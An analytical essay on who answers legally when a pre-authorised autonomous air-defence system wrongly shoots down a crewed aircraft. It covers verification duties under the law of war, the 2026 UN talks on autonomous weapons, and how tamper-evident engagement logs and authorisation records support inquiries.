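1. The law of war binds the people who plan and order force.
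2. They fulfil their duties by using their judgement on adequate information.
3. A narrow envelope lets a commander foresee what the system will hit.
4. A commander who authorises such an envelope can therefore fulfil those duties in advance.

Hardly anyone disputes that some human must answer for the shot. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), places legal obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". But this does not show which human must answer. Carey complains in his Lieber Institute article that when NATO's command-and-control specialists were asked where in the process a human must remain responsible, they concluded only that it depends on the impact of the decision at the time.

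The first step also assumes an armed conflict. In a working paper on weapons that target people, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) points out that human rights law applies outside armed conflict and allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. An envelope over a base in peacetime would need a different and stronger justification.

The second step rests mainly on Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. Defensive fire counts as an attack because the protocol defines attacks as violence against the adversary, "in offence or in defence". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its Law of War Manual also requires confirming that the object of an attack is the intended target.

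What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A commander with an afternoon and a telephone line to air traffic control can check far more than a gunner with ten seconds. This is the best argument for the envelope. However, the gunner can at least look at the particular object that appears on the radar that night, while the commander knows nothing about it when setting the envelope.

### Verifying an object nobody has seen

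Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides verification into four tasks in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The attacker has to gather information about the target, assess its reliability, decide whether the law permits attacking that type of object, and confirm that the target is of that type. An attacker may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle a sensor has found is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van.

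Halvik's commander can decide in the afternoon that one-way attack drones are lawful targets and that the system needs 98% certainty. But the radar, camera and classifier can confirm that an object is one of those drones only after it appears at 02:10. On Sari's analysis, the fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong, because authorisation fulfils only part of the duty and the rest must be fulfilled during the raid.

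The Red Cross places the human decision earlier, at activation. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) objects that people who use autonomous weapons cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. As Sari summarises its position, machines may not make legal determinations, so when users activate a weapon they must be satisfied that every strike it could make, across the whole area and period, will be lawful. By that test, Halvik's commander could rely on the envelope only if no helicopter was likely to be in the sector, however good the camera was.

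Sari replies that the Red Cross also wants information to be gathered and analysed during an attack, and that only the machine can do this in a weapon that selects its own targets. If a human had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. But Red Cross representative Laurent Gisel said the organisation wanted to ban only two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects operators cannot adequately predict and those that target people (Al-Monitor, 2026).

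Sari seems right that part of the duty must be met after activation, but it is hard to see how the system can meet it. The article considers three options. The system can return the decision to a person, which brings back the delay. It can make the assessment itself, but current systems cannot weigh civilian harm. Or it can break off whenever an engagement raises a question it cannot answer. Halvik's envelope uses the third option when cloud blocks the camera, because the missing value prevents the shot. That rule does not help when both sensors classify a helicopter as a drone with high confidence, because nothing then triggers the system to break off.

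The two positions are closer in practice than in theory. A commander who closes the airspace and also requires a check on each object largely satisfies both. They differ most when the airspace cannot be closed. Under Sari's analysis, a sufficiently good classifier could compensate, while the Red Cross would want autonomous interception to remain unauthorised.

### What a commander can foresee

The third step depends on what has to be foreseeable. Halvik's commander can foresee the kind of object, the place and the largest possible number of launches. The system's error rate is also foreseeable, but errors that are rare for one commander add up across many bases. The classifier in the earlier example produced 0.015 false alarms per raid, so a commander could serve a whole tour without seeing one. If fifty bases each open such an envelope on twenty nights, the 1,000 openings will produce about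 15 false alarms.

No base commander could have predicted any particular one of those 15 errors, but the ministry that approved the system for all fifty bases should have expected them and known how many the other bounds were likely to stop. Part of the responsibility therefore belongs to whoever decided that the error rate was acceptable, and a rule that covers only the officer who signed the envelope would leave that part out.

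These figures also assume that the classifier performs as it did in testing. Critics object that learned software can fail in ways no commander could foresee. For example, frost on the camera housing might hide a helicopter's rotor blades and make it look like a fixed-wing drone. The limits on area, time and number of shots would still apply and would reduce the possible number of victims, but they don't settle who answers for them.

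Who answers for the shot depends on who should have known that frost could affect the camera. If the manual warned that nobody had tested the camera below freezing, a commander who opened the envelope on a frosty night took a known risk. If the developer saw the problem in tests and left it out of the manual, the developer is at fault. If nobody could reasonably have known, punishing an individual would be unfair, although the state could still compensate the families. Hidden faults in ordinary missiles raise the same problem, but it is worse with learned classifiers because they can have many more such faults. The draft by the GGE on LAWS therefore calls for realistic simulations and for training in the system's limitations.

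Circumstances may also change after the commander signs. Suppose a trawler sails into the debris area at 01:00. Article 57 requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A 20-minute window gives the duty officer regular occasions to ask whether either is true. But if the coastguard knows about the trawler and nobody at Halvik does, the danger is not apparent to anyone who could close the envelope. The commander's mistake was then to authorise the envelope without arranging for the coastguard to call Halvik.

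### When everyone has an excuse

An envelope involves more people than a single approval does, and each of them can point to someone else.

| What went wrong | Who should answer first | What could shift the blame |
|---|---|---|
| The speed limits admitted ordinary helicopters | The commander | Air traffic control supplied wrong traffic data |
| The envelope opened with a condition unmet | The duty officer | The console showed the condition as met |
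| A software update had no winter tests | The official who accepted it | The manufacturer hid poor results |
| The supervisor saw the error and did nothing | The supervisor | The stop order would have come too late |
| Every person and part worked as planned, but nobody reported the flight | Perhaps no individual at the base | The operator of the helicopter broke a reporting rule |

Bode and Watts say that a supervisor's control at a console is sometimes meaningless. When it is, it would be unjust to blame the supervisor, who is also likely to be the most junior person in the table. The force that assigned twelve engagements to one supervisor should answer for relying on that person.

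Carey argues that advance limits make responsibility easier to trace, because investigators can ask whether a commander classified an area correctly, whether the system was certified honestly and whether the level of autonomy suited the operation. These are better questions than what an operator was thinking during four seconds at night. But they don't help with the last row of the table, or with an accident caused by several small mistakes, none serious enough to punish.

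One remedy is for the commander to answer for the whole envelope, including whether other people's assurances were good enough to rely on. The commander would have to explain the decision, correct the fault and, where necessary, lose the command, but need not go to prison for a fault the manufacturer concealed.

Outsiders have more trouble telling who is responsible at higher levels. Human Rights Watch's review of the American directive cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. In 2023 an official declined to comment on individual weapons. The public cannot learn who accepted the risk if it cannot find out whether a review took place.

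### A human signature on a machine's judgement

Carey thinks that approval of each shot has become a poor basis for holding someone responsible. It requires a working radio link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He writes that an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds "is not exercising judgment", and that the approval often makes the machine's judgement look like a human's. He considers a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions worse than none.

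That last claim goes too far. Suppose that operators with three seconds per track refuse 20% of wrong engagements and 2% of correct ones. They would stop two of every ten wrong engagements, which might save two crews. In a raid of 40 attack drones, they would mistakenly refuse to engage about one. Whether requiring approval is worthwhile depends mostly on how many drones get through while operators are deciding about others. But if operators refuse right and wrong engagements equally often, their approvals are no better than chance and Carey's description fits. A force can test its operators by including false tracks in exercises.

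Hurried approval is worse than none if it makes other people less careful and so causes some of the errors it was meant to catch. A commander might accept a wider speed band, or a ministry might skip a test, because "someone checks every shot anyway".

Individual approval is worth keeping where time allows, for two further reasons. First, if the operator is distracted, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, whereas one in automatic mode does. Second, the conditions that Carey calls ideal are fairly common against slow drones. In the earlier example, one operator had time to approve 13 engagements. Carey himself accepts that deliberate approval is still possible in calmer environments.

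He would attach responsibility to decisions that commanders can make at human speed, such as which targets a system may engage and where. He also cites a proposal by David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, to turn the law-of-war checklist into weights that a commander sets and a machine optimises against. The commander who set the weights would then be accountable. For air defence, plain limits seem better, because a commander can picture a sector 4–12 km out to sea but could hardly predict which shots would change if the weight on civilian harm rose from 0.6 to 0.7.

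Carey's criticism of quick approvals can also apply to envelopes. If software drafts 20 envelopes and a commander has an hour to sign them all, the commander has three minutes for each, or about 16 seconds for each of its eleven bounds. Like the operator's approval, such a signature makes the machine's judgement look like a human's, but it covers a whole night of shots. The commander's responsibility is real only if they had enough time and information to refuse.

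### Judgement and control

The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while Human Rights Watch and many of the states that want a treaty prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch takes control to include both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The Pentagon removed several references to control from the directive in 2023, and an official explained that the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgement.

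Neither phrase is precise. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not specify what level is appropriate or who decides, and Watts calls the American standard "ambiguous and possibly elastic". In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control, but "meaningful" also needs interpretation.

The standards can give different answers for the close-in gun in the override example. It opens fire 8 seconds after an engagement appears on the console, but a stop order takes 11 seconds to work. Suppose a commander has studied the test results, closed the airspace and put the gun in automatic mode for 20 minutes over empty water. This could satisfy the American standard, because a well-informed person judged the use of force beforehand and operators can stop later bursts. It would probably fail Human Rights Watch's standard, because nobody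 can stop the first burst once the engagement appears. Some other supporters of meaningful control would accept the advance limits as a form of control.

If the gun waits another four seconds, it satisfies both standards. Meeting the stricter one therefore lets the drone come closer, by a distance that a commander can measure, and this may well be acceptable against propeller drones. Against jet drones, there is a stronger argument for accepting a first burst that nobody can stop, but also a greater need to be sure that the water is empty.

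The GGE draft combines the two phrases into "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Sari reports that delegations have repeatedly criticised the idea as vague, but would rather leave it open than have the group adopt a hasty definition. Each state can therefore decide whether its own guns comply, so the standard does more to help careful commanders than to restrain careless ones.

### When nobody is on board

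Drone defence avoids some of the most serious objections to autonomous weapons. The ICRC warns in a working paper that weapons which target people could attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. An uncrewed drone has nobody aboard who could surrender or be killed. Since 2021 the ICRC has also proposed limiting other autonomous weapons to targets such as objects that are military by nature, which include attack drones. Even Human Rights Watch conceded that the American exception for local defence against saturation attacks, which covers only weapons that fire at equipment, "may be legitimate".

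The absence of a crew on an attacking drone matters a great deal when the system identifies the target correctly and the wreckage falls into the sea, but it does not protect the crew of a misidentified helicopter. A rule against firing at crewed aircraft protects them only to the extent that the system can recognise them. When deciding how carefully to verify targets, a commander should therefore treat the weapon as one that can kill people.

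Debris can kill people even when the system has identified the target correctly. Human Rights Watch noticed that the American definition of "unintended engagement" changed in 2023. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" persons or objects that operators did not intend to target, while the 2023 definition covers only force "against" them. If a missile hits a real drone and the wreckage falls on a block of flats, the definition apparently no longer covers the damage to the flats. The Pentagon official said, however, that the aim was to broaden the definition. Under either wording, the laws of war still prohibit attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

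Sari argues that nobody can weigh military advantage against civilian harm without knowing the specific target and its surroundings. Air defence is an easier case than most, because both vary less than they would for a weapon used against vehicles in a town. The advantage lies in stopping a warhead of roughly known size from reaching a known site, and the houses under the flight path are on a map. A commander might reasonably decide hours in advance that stopping a Shahed is worth some wreckage in a warehouse district that will be empty at night.

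Decoys complicate this judgement. If two-fifths of the drones in a raid carry no warhead, the expected benefit of each interception is lower, but the wreckage is still dangerous. That may not change the decision to intercept over warehouses, but it could over flats, where an operator who can see that an object is probably a decoy ought to let it pass.

### From air defence to other weapons

Bode and Watts worry that if armed forces get used to supervisors who rarely intervene in air defence, they may come to regard that as enough control for any weapon. Watts cites research suggesting that air defence has already shaped what people consider appropriate. In the same evidence, Watts quotes a submission to the UN talks in 2020, in which the United States described decades of "substantial State practice" with autonomous functions. A government can use that history to argue that new weapons don't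 need new rules.

Carey's own argument moves in the direction that worries them, from Aegis ships, which fire mostly at missiles over the sea, to attack drones that cross villages. But Carey proposes the map because of that difference. The American exemption for saturation attacks also widened in 2023.

The drift is not inevitable. The Patriot accidents in 2003 made practice stricter for a time, because commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode. Much depends on what other forces take from the precedent. Halvik's envelope relies on closed airspace, uncrewed targets, 20-minute windows and a supervisor who can stop the interceptors. A drone that hunts vehicles in a town lacks most of these conditions. Air defence is a precedent for tight limits if governments cite the conditions along with the weapon, but Bode and Watts are right to worry if governments cite only the fact that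 ships have fired automatically since the 1980s.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

An international agreement could set such conditions, but states have not yet agreed to negotiate one. They are discussing the issue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023 the convention's members asked an expert group to draw up elements of a possible instrument. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Support for negotiating on the basis of these elements grew from 42 states in September 2025 to over 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

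Delegations agreed on the report, but Austria complained that a few had made fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Russia saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

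The review conference in November did not start negotiations on a binding protocol, although a majority had backed negotiating one by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened over the final night. Around two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, the states had settled on a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains open. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition. The convention's 128 members will continue talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

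The expert group's draft of December 2025 contained no exemption for defensive systems. A weapon could count as autonomous even if a person had set its target parameters, and even if its users employed it only against objects. The draft would therefore have covered a pre-authorised envelope, although it left open whether some types of system could be excluded later. Coverage alone did not ban a system, but states were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Halvik's table has a row for each of these four limits. States were also to keep the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters and make sure that people could deactivate it in time.

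The wording adopted in September 2026 is less clear about drone defence. As quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, it describes a system capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". A government could argue that this excludes a weapon that fires only at uncrewed drones, but the word "capable" suggests otherwise, since the same interceptor could bring down a helicopter. Sari also points out that the definition may cover sensors and software that merely could contribute to an engagement. The national radar network that feeds Halvik might then count as part of the weapon and need its own legal review.

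Less than two weeks after the conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again called for the narrower ban, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Halvik's envelope would remain lawful under such a ban as long as its targets were drones, and its commander would still have to answer for the helicopter under existing law.

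## What must be recorded

The commander can answer for the helicopter only if someone can find out why the system fired at it. An inquiry has to settle five questions:

1. Did the commander have good reason to authorise the envelope?
2. Was it open at the time, with every activation condition true?
3. Did the track meet each bound?
4. Could anyone have stopped the shot?
5. What did the interceptor hit?

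To answer the first question, the commander must record the reasons for the authorisation before the raid, because an officer who writes them down after an accident already knows which ones will matter. These reasons go into an authorisation record, which also shows who set which bounds, when, and how long they apply. Answering the other four questions requires measurements from the raid itself, some of them only fractions of a second apart. These go into an engagement log, a time-stamped record of the system's sensor data, conclusions, checks and actions.

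Witness accounts cannot replace the log. Several of the Vincennes crew told investigators that the Iranian airliner had been descending, but data tapes from the ship's combat system showed that it had not.

### The authorisation record

| Field | What to enter | Example from Halvik |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Name, post and source of authority | Base commander, under a named order |
| Grounds | Expected threat, expected traffic, alternatives considered | Up to 40 jet drones; one operator could approve about 14 |
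| Bounds and activation conditions | Exact values, as loaded into the software | Eleven bounds, four conditions |
| Start and expiry | Dates and times | One night, 23:00 to 05:00 |
| Versions | Classifier, envelope check, maps | Each version number and its release date |
| Test evidence | Conditions tested and known gaps | No camera tests below freezing |
| Advice | Who was asked, and what they answered | Air traffic control's list of flights; a lawyer's objection |
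| Changes | Every renewal, amendment and revocation, with its author | Sector reduced at 21:40 |

The grounds for pre-authorisation are the part of the record that busy officers are most likely to neglect. They should be specific enough for another officer to disagree with. "High threat" is too vague for an inquiry to examine, but it could question the figures in the example. If one operator can approve about 14 engagements, three could approve about 40, so the commander has to explain why three were not on duty. The reason may be that the base had only one trained operator that week.

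The bounds in the record must be the ones the software used. If the commander signs a ceiling of 2,500 metres and a clerk types 25,000 into the system, the signed page will not show the error. The system can prevent this mismatch by generating the page from the file it is about to load. It should also record when the commander opened the page and when they signed it, because three minutes for a whole night's envelope suggests that the commander did not read it closely.

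### The engagement log

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Envelope state | Every opening and closing, and the evidence for each activation condition |
| Sensor data | Raw radar data and images, where each sensor was pointing, results of health tests |
| Track history | Position, speed and height since detection; every merger, split and change of number |
| Classification | Label, confidence, runner-up labels, and the time of the evidence behind them |
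| Envelope check | For each bound, the measured value, its margin of error and the result: met, not met or unknown |
| Supervisor's display | What the console showed, including alerts |
| Supervisor's actions | Panels opened, orders given, shifts begun and ended |
| Effector | Launch, flight path, state of the radio link, moment it stopped accepting commands |
| Outcome | Hit or miss, place, debris, and what the object turned out to be |

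An inquiry needs the raw data to check the classifier's labels. If an entry reads "attack drone, 99%", investigators need the image to judge whether a person would have agreed. They also need all eleven results and the measurements behind them, not just "engagement permitted", because heights of 300 metres and 2,490 metres are both within the ceiling but suggest different things about the object.

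The log should store what the console displayed as well as the data behind it, because a later version of the software might display the same data differently. On the Gettysburg, friendly jets appeared as unknown contacts, and nobody can judge that crew fairly without knowing this.

These records take up less space than they might seem to. An infrared camera that takes 30 images a second, each of 640 by 512 pixels at two bytes per pixel, produces about 24 gigabytes during a 20-minute opening. Ten openings a week would produce about 12 terabytes a year. Raw radar signals can take up far more, so a base may have to keep only the signals from the minutes around each proposed engagement.

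### Refusals and near misses

The log should include refusals as well as shots, because a log of shots alone would leave out most of the evidence about mistakes. In the earlier example, 50 bases opened their envelopes 1,000 times and the classifier produced about 15 false alarms. Suppose the other bounds stop nine in ten of these. The force can then expect 13.5 refusals and 1.5 wrong shots. There is a 22% chance (e⁻¹·⁵) of no wrong shots, in which case a log of shots would contain no sign of the problem, while the refusals would almost certainly reveal it.

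Refusals also show which bounds block real attack drones. If the system refuses to engage thirty drones in a month under the direction bound because their tracks broke behind the same headland, the base probably needs another radar there. These entries also help detect gradual changes in how a base uses its envelope.

A near miss is harder to define than a refusal. A workable definition is an engagement of a harmless object that only one bound or one person prevented. A helicopter that fails six bounds was never in much danger. One that meets ten bounds and fails only on the camera's certainty would have been hit if that certainty had been slightly higher. The software can find such cases by counting failed bounds, but someone still has to establish that the object was harmless, because the helicopter and a badly lit attack drone look alike in the log.

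The log also needs the cases where a supervisor stopped a shot, so that the force can calculate how often supervision works.

### A wrong shot at Halvik

Suppose the medical helicopter and a real attack drone approach Halvik at almost the same time. The base now limits the supervisor to six open engagements. The log, shortened here, contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:09:29 | Radar opens track 417 at 25 km: 185 km/h, 310 m high |
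| 02:10:00 | Radar opens track 422 at 25 km: 210 km/h, 300 m high, no transponder reply |
| 02:13:20 | Engagement of 422 refused: radar certainty 98.3%, camera certainty 31% |
| 02:13:44 | 417 meets every bound: radar 98.8%, camera 99.1%. Launch held, six engagements open |
| 02:13:46 | Radar shows 417 and 422 as one object |
| 02:13:53 | Radar shows two objects again: 417 at 210 km/h, 422 at 185 km/h |
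| 02:14:00 | An earlier engagement ends. 417 meets every bound: radar 98.3%, camera 99.1% (image from 02:13:44). Interceptor 9 launched |
| 02:14:02 | Engagement of 422 refused: radar 98.8%, camera 31% (image from 02:13:20) |
| 02:14:03.0 | Supervisor opens the panel for engagement 411 |
| 02:14:35.8 | Supervisor opens the panel for 417 |
| 02:14:43.8 | Supervisor orders 417 stopped |
| 02:14:45.0 | Interceptor 9 stops accepting commands |
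| 02:14:45.8 | Transmitter sends the stop order |
| 02:15:00 | Interceptor 9 hits the object on track 417 |
| 02:31:00 | Coastguard reports a medical helicopter missing at that position |

The speeds show that the radar software swapped the track numbers. Before the two objects merged on the radar, 417 flew at 185 km/h and 422 at 210. Afterwards, 417 flew at 210 and 422 at 185. It is unlikely that one aircraft sped up by 25 km/h in the same seven seconds that the other slowed down by 25. Track 417 was therefore the drone before the merge and the helicopter after it.

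The camera had classified both objects correctly, with 99.1% confidence that the drone was a drone and only 31% that the helicopter was one. But the software stored these scores by track number, so after the swap it applied the drone's 99.1% to the helicopter. The envelope check then allowed a shot at the helicopter and, two seconds later, rejected one at the drone. The radar's confidence score did not prevent this, because the radar had misclassified the helicopter as a drone from the start.

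Track 417 met every bound at 02:13:44, but the supervisor already had six engagements open, so the launch waited 16 seconds, which gave the swap time to happen. Halvik's bound requires three seconds of certainty from the camera but does not specify how recent those seconds must be. An inquiry would question both the commander, who signed that wording, and the developers, who decided that a camera result would be kept after a merger.

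The supervisor did well to recognise a problem and order a stop within eight seconds of opening the panel, but the order came 0.8 seconds too late. Before that, the supervisor had spent almost 33 seconds on engagement 411 while the time to stop the other interceptor was running out.

If the log had contained only "all bounds met" and a launch time, the shot would have looked correct. Investigators needed the track history, the age of the camera image and the records of two refused engagements to find the cause.

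### Clocks

The 0.8 seconds may decide who is to blame. If the interceptor had already stopped accepting commands, the supervisor was too late. If the order arrived first, the interceptor ignored a valid order and the manufacturer has a serious fault to explain. But the two times come from different clocks, one in the interceptor and one at the transmitter. The order of two events is certain only if

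gap between the recorded times > possible error of one clock + possible error of the other

If each clock may be wrong by half a second, their combined error could reach one second, so nobody can tell which event came first. With clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, it would be certain that the order was late.

An ordinary quartz clock can drift by almost a second a day, so the devices have to synchronise regularly. Satellite navigation supplies very accurate time, but attackers often jam it, so a base needs its own reference clock connected by cable. Each device should log its measured difference from that clock so that investigators can correct the times afterwards. This is safer than letting a device set its clock back during a raid, which could give two different events the same recorded time.

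Messages provide a second way to establish the order of events. If the interceptor numbers its own events and reports "commands locked" as event 88 and "stop order received" as event 89, their order is certain without synchronisation. This works only while the radio link can carry the report.

### Making changes visible

People with access to a log may have a strong reason to change it after an accident. The usual protection is to link the entries with digests. A digest is a short code calculated from a piece of data, 64 characters long with the common method SHA-256. Any change to the data, even from "210 km/h" to "185 km/h", produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same one. Each digest also covers the digest before it:

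digest of entry n = H(entry n, digest of entry n − 1)

H is the method used to calculate the digests. If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 1,000, the digests for that entry and every later one no longer match.

The chain alone does not stop an insider, who can alter entry 40 and recalculate the remaining 961 digests in a fraction of a second. Halvik could limit this by sending its latest digest to the national warning centre every ten seconds. The insider could then rewrite only the last few seconds of entries without being detected. The centre could also detect if someone deleted the end of the log, because it would hold a digest that the shortened log could not produce. The digest reveals nothing about the entries, so a government could publish one the morning after an accident and release the log years later, when it no longer needs to be secret.

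A digest shows that an entry has not changed since the system wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the system recorded everything. Counting interceptors can help reveal missing launch entries. If the base had 40 interceptors at midnight and 29 at dawn, the log should contain 11 launches.

### Copies, and what to do when recording fails

An interceptor usually destroys itself, and an attack drone may hit the console or the launcher. Log entries therefore have to leave each device before it is destroyed. Interceptors can transmit their data in flight, and the base can keep one copy in a protected recorder near the console and another several kilometres away. During jamming, devices store entries and send them later. Some data from an interceptor's last seconds will be lost, and the log should mark that gap.

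The system also needs a rule for what happens when a recorder fails during a raid. If the system keeps firing autonomously without a record, it may make a mistake that nobody can investigate, but if it stops, a broken disk can disable the automatic defence. A reasonable compromise is to let it continue as long as one local recorder works, even if the remote copies are lost. If the last local recorder fails, a human must again approve each target. Two local recorders with separate power supplies would make this rare and would cost little compared with a radar.

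American commanders in the 1991 Gulf War had portable data recorders for the Patriot system but did not use them because they worried that a recorder might shut the system down, according to the US General Accounting Office's 1992 report on a Patriot failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Israeli data showed that Patriot lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. The cause was a small error in how the software calculated time, which grew the longer the system ran. The Army wrote a correction, but it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after a battery that had been running for about 100 hours failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Recordings from the American batteries might have revealed the fault sooner.

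Designers can address the commanders' concern with a one-way connection that lets the weapon send data to the recorder but physically prevents the recorder from sending anything back.

### Replay

In a replay, engineers run the recorded sensor data through the same software to reproduce its decisions. At Halvik, this would confirm that the radar software swaps the two track numbers whenever it receives that data. It would also show whether a proposed correction works, such as erasing the camera results of both tracks when they merge. With that correction, the check would reject track 417 at 02:14:00 and the camera would have to look again.

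The correction requires another three seconds of camera time, which lets a jet drone come 375 metres closer. In a dense raid with many mergers, the camera may not have time to check every track. To help measure these drawbacks, engineers can replay all earlier openings under the new rule and count how many real drones it would have rejected.

Engineers can replay a decision exactly only if the base has kept the version of the classifier that made it, the classifier's settings, and the order in which data arrived. The order matters because a program that handles many inputs in parallel may give a different result if two of them are swapped. The engineers may also need the same type of processor. If a replay produces a different decision from the original, the difference is worth investigating.

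A replay with changed rules is reliable only up to the first decision that differs from the original. If the system had not launched an interceptor at track 417, the supervisor would have looked at other panels and the next interceptor would have gone elsewhere. The recording contains only what happened after the launch, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it.

### Keeping and reading the log

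Investigators often learn of a problem after ordinary data would have been erased. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the event. Later that year Congress voted to require 25-hour recorders on new airliners. A drone defence should automatically lock the whole night's data after any launch, any stop ordered by a supervisor, or any report of a missing aircraft.

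A base might delete raw images from quiet nights after a few months, provided someone has examined the near misses. It should keep the authorisation records and the written entries of the engagement log for decades. These take up little space, and criminal cases can begin many years later because the statute of the International Criminal Court sets no time limit for war crimes.

Deciding who can access the log is harder than storing it. The unit needs its log the next morning to learn from the raid, but should not be able to delete any of it. An investigator outside the chain of command should be able to read it without the commander's consent. An enemy who obtained it would learn, for example, that Halvik never fires automatically at tracks that begin less than 15 km away. That is a good reason to encrypt the log and keep the bounds secret while the base uses them. But a court can hear secret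 evidence in private, so the risk does little to justify withholding the log from one.

Outsiders had no access to launch logs after the explosion over Bahrain in March 2026, so independent analysts had to work out what part a Patriot had played. A log would have quickly shown whether a battery had fired and where its missile went.

### Comparison with flight recorders

Airliners carry the best-known recorders of this kind. American rules require airliners built since 2002 to record at least 88 types of measurement, such as speed, height and the position of the controls. A second recorder stores the sound in the cockpit. The memory has to survive a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire of 1,100 °C. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Nearly two years later, searchers recovered both of its recorders from a depth of almost 4,000 metres, and investigators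 could read them.

Even flight recorders can fail. When a Jeju Air jet crashed at Muan in South Korea in December 2024, killing 179 people, both of its recorders had stopped about four minutes earlier. An engagement recorder needs its own battery, because the most important moments may come after the power fails.

An engagement log must preserve the evidence for each conclusion as well as the conclusion itself, because it describes somebody else's aircraft through radar and a camera. This is harder to get right than the work of a flight recorder, which measures the aircraft that carries it and is usually accurate. The log depends less on an armoured box than a flight recorder does, because it can send most of its data to safe storage over a cable, which an airliner above the ocean cannot do.

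The larger difference is who investigates. Under international rules, an air accident investigation aims to prevent another accident, not to assign blame, and the rules restrict the release of cockpit recordings so that crews will speak freely. A military inquiry may lead to a trial, and the force that fired may also own the only log. Flight 752's recorders were working when the first missile hit, but they captured only what happened aboard. Evidence of the reasons for the launch had to come from the missile crew and its equipment, which Iran controlled. Canadian ministers complained that Iran's final report contained no hard evidence.

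Armed forces could hold two separate investigations, as the American services do after aircraft accidents. One board looks for causes and may promise witnesses confidentiality, while another collects evidence for discipline and the courts. Both can use the same engagement log, because its accuracy doesn't depend on a promise of confidentiality, as the truthfulness of the supervisor's interview does.

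### What a log cannot show

The Halvik log shows that the panel for engagement 411 stayed open for almost 33 seconds, but not whether the supervisor was studying a difficult case or looking away. An eye tracker could show where the supervisor looked, and a microphone could record a remark to a colleague, but neither would prove what the supervisor understood. An interview may help, although memory is unreliable here too, as it was for the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that didn't exist.

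Exercises give better evidence about supervisors in general. If 20 supervisors see the same panel with the same swapped tracks and only three notice the swap within 30 seconds, the display is probably at fault. If 17 notice it, the inquiry has more reason to ask about this supervisor.

The log also cannot contain facts that never reached the base. It has no entry for the helicopter's flight plan because nobody reported the flight. To learn whether the pilot tried to report it, the inquiry has to ask the hospital and the air traffic controllers. For a learned classifier, the log can show the image and the label but not a reason that a person would recognise. Engineers can cover parts of the image and run the classifier again to see which parts influenced the label, but this gives them a clue at best.

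Recording also affects how supervisors behave. If investigators treat an unopened panel as negligence, supervisors will learn to open every panel briefly. Supervision would then look careful in the log, but supervisors would have less time to notice anything. A force should therefore avoid measuring performance by the number of panels opened.

### The American defence bill for 2027

American policy does not yet specify in detail what an autonomous weapon must record in each engagement. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a general record-keeping duty in its draft of the annual defence policy act. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would require autonomous weapons to keep "records of target selection data and logic" and to give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data. It would also require the Pentagon to set up a repository of system failures, unintended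 behaviour and near misses.

"Data" would plausibly cover the sensor, track and classification fields. "Logic" is straightforward for an envelope check, which can list eleven results. A neural network has no such list, so the most useful reading of "logic" would require a force to keep its inputs, outputs and exact software version so that engineers can replay the decision. Neither word clearly covers the supervisor's display or the commander's grounds, so a regulation based on the act would have to add them.

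The repository could be more valuable than any single log, because 15 false alarms across 50 bases look like a pattern only to someone who sees all of them. It would need a common definition of a near miss and the number of openings at each base, since three near misses in 20 openings is a much higher rate than three in 1,000. It would also need people willing to report. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and controllers since 1976, and those who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Without similar protection, a military repository may receive few reports from the units with the most near misses. Someone would also have to read the reports. The committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

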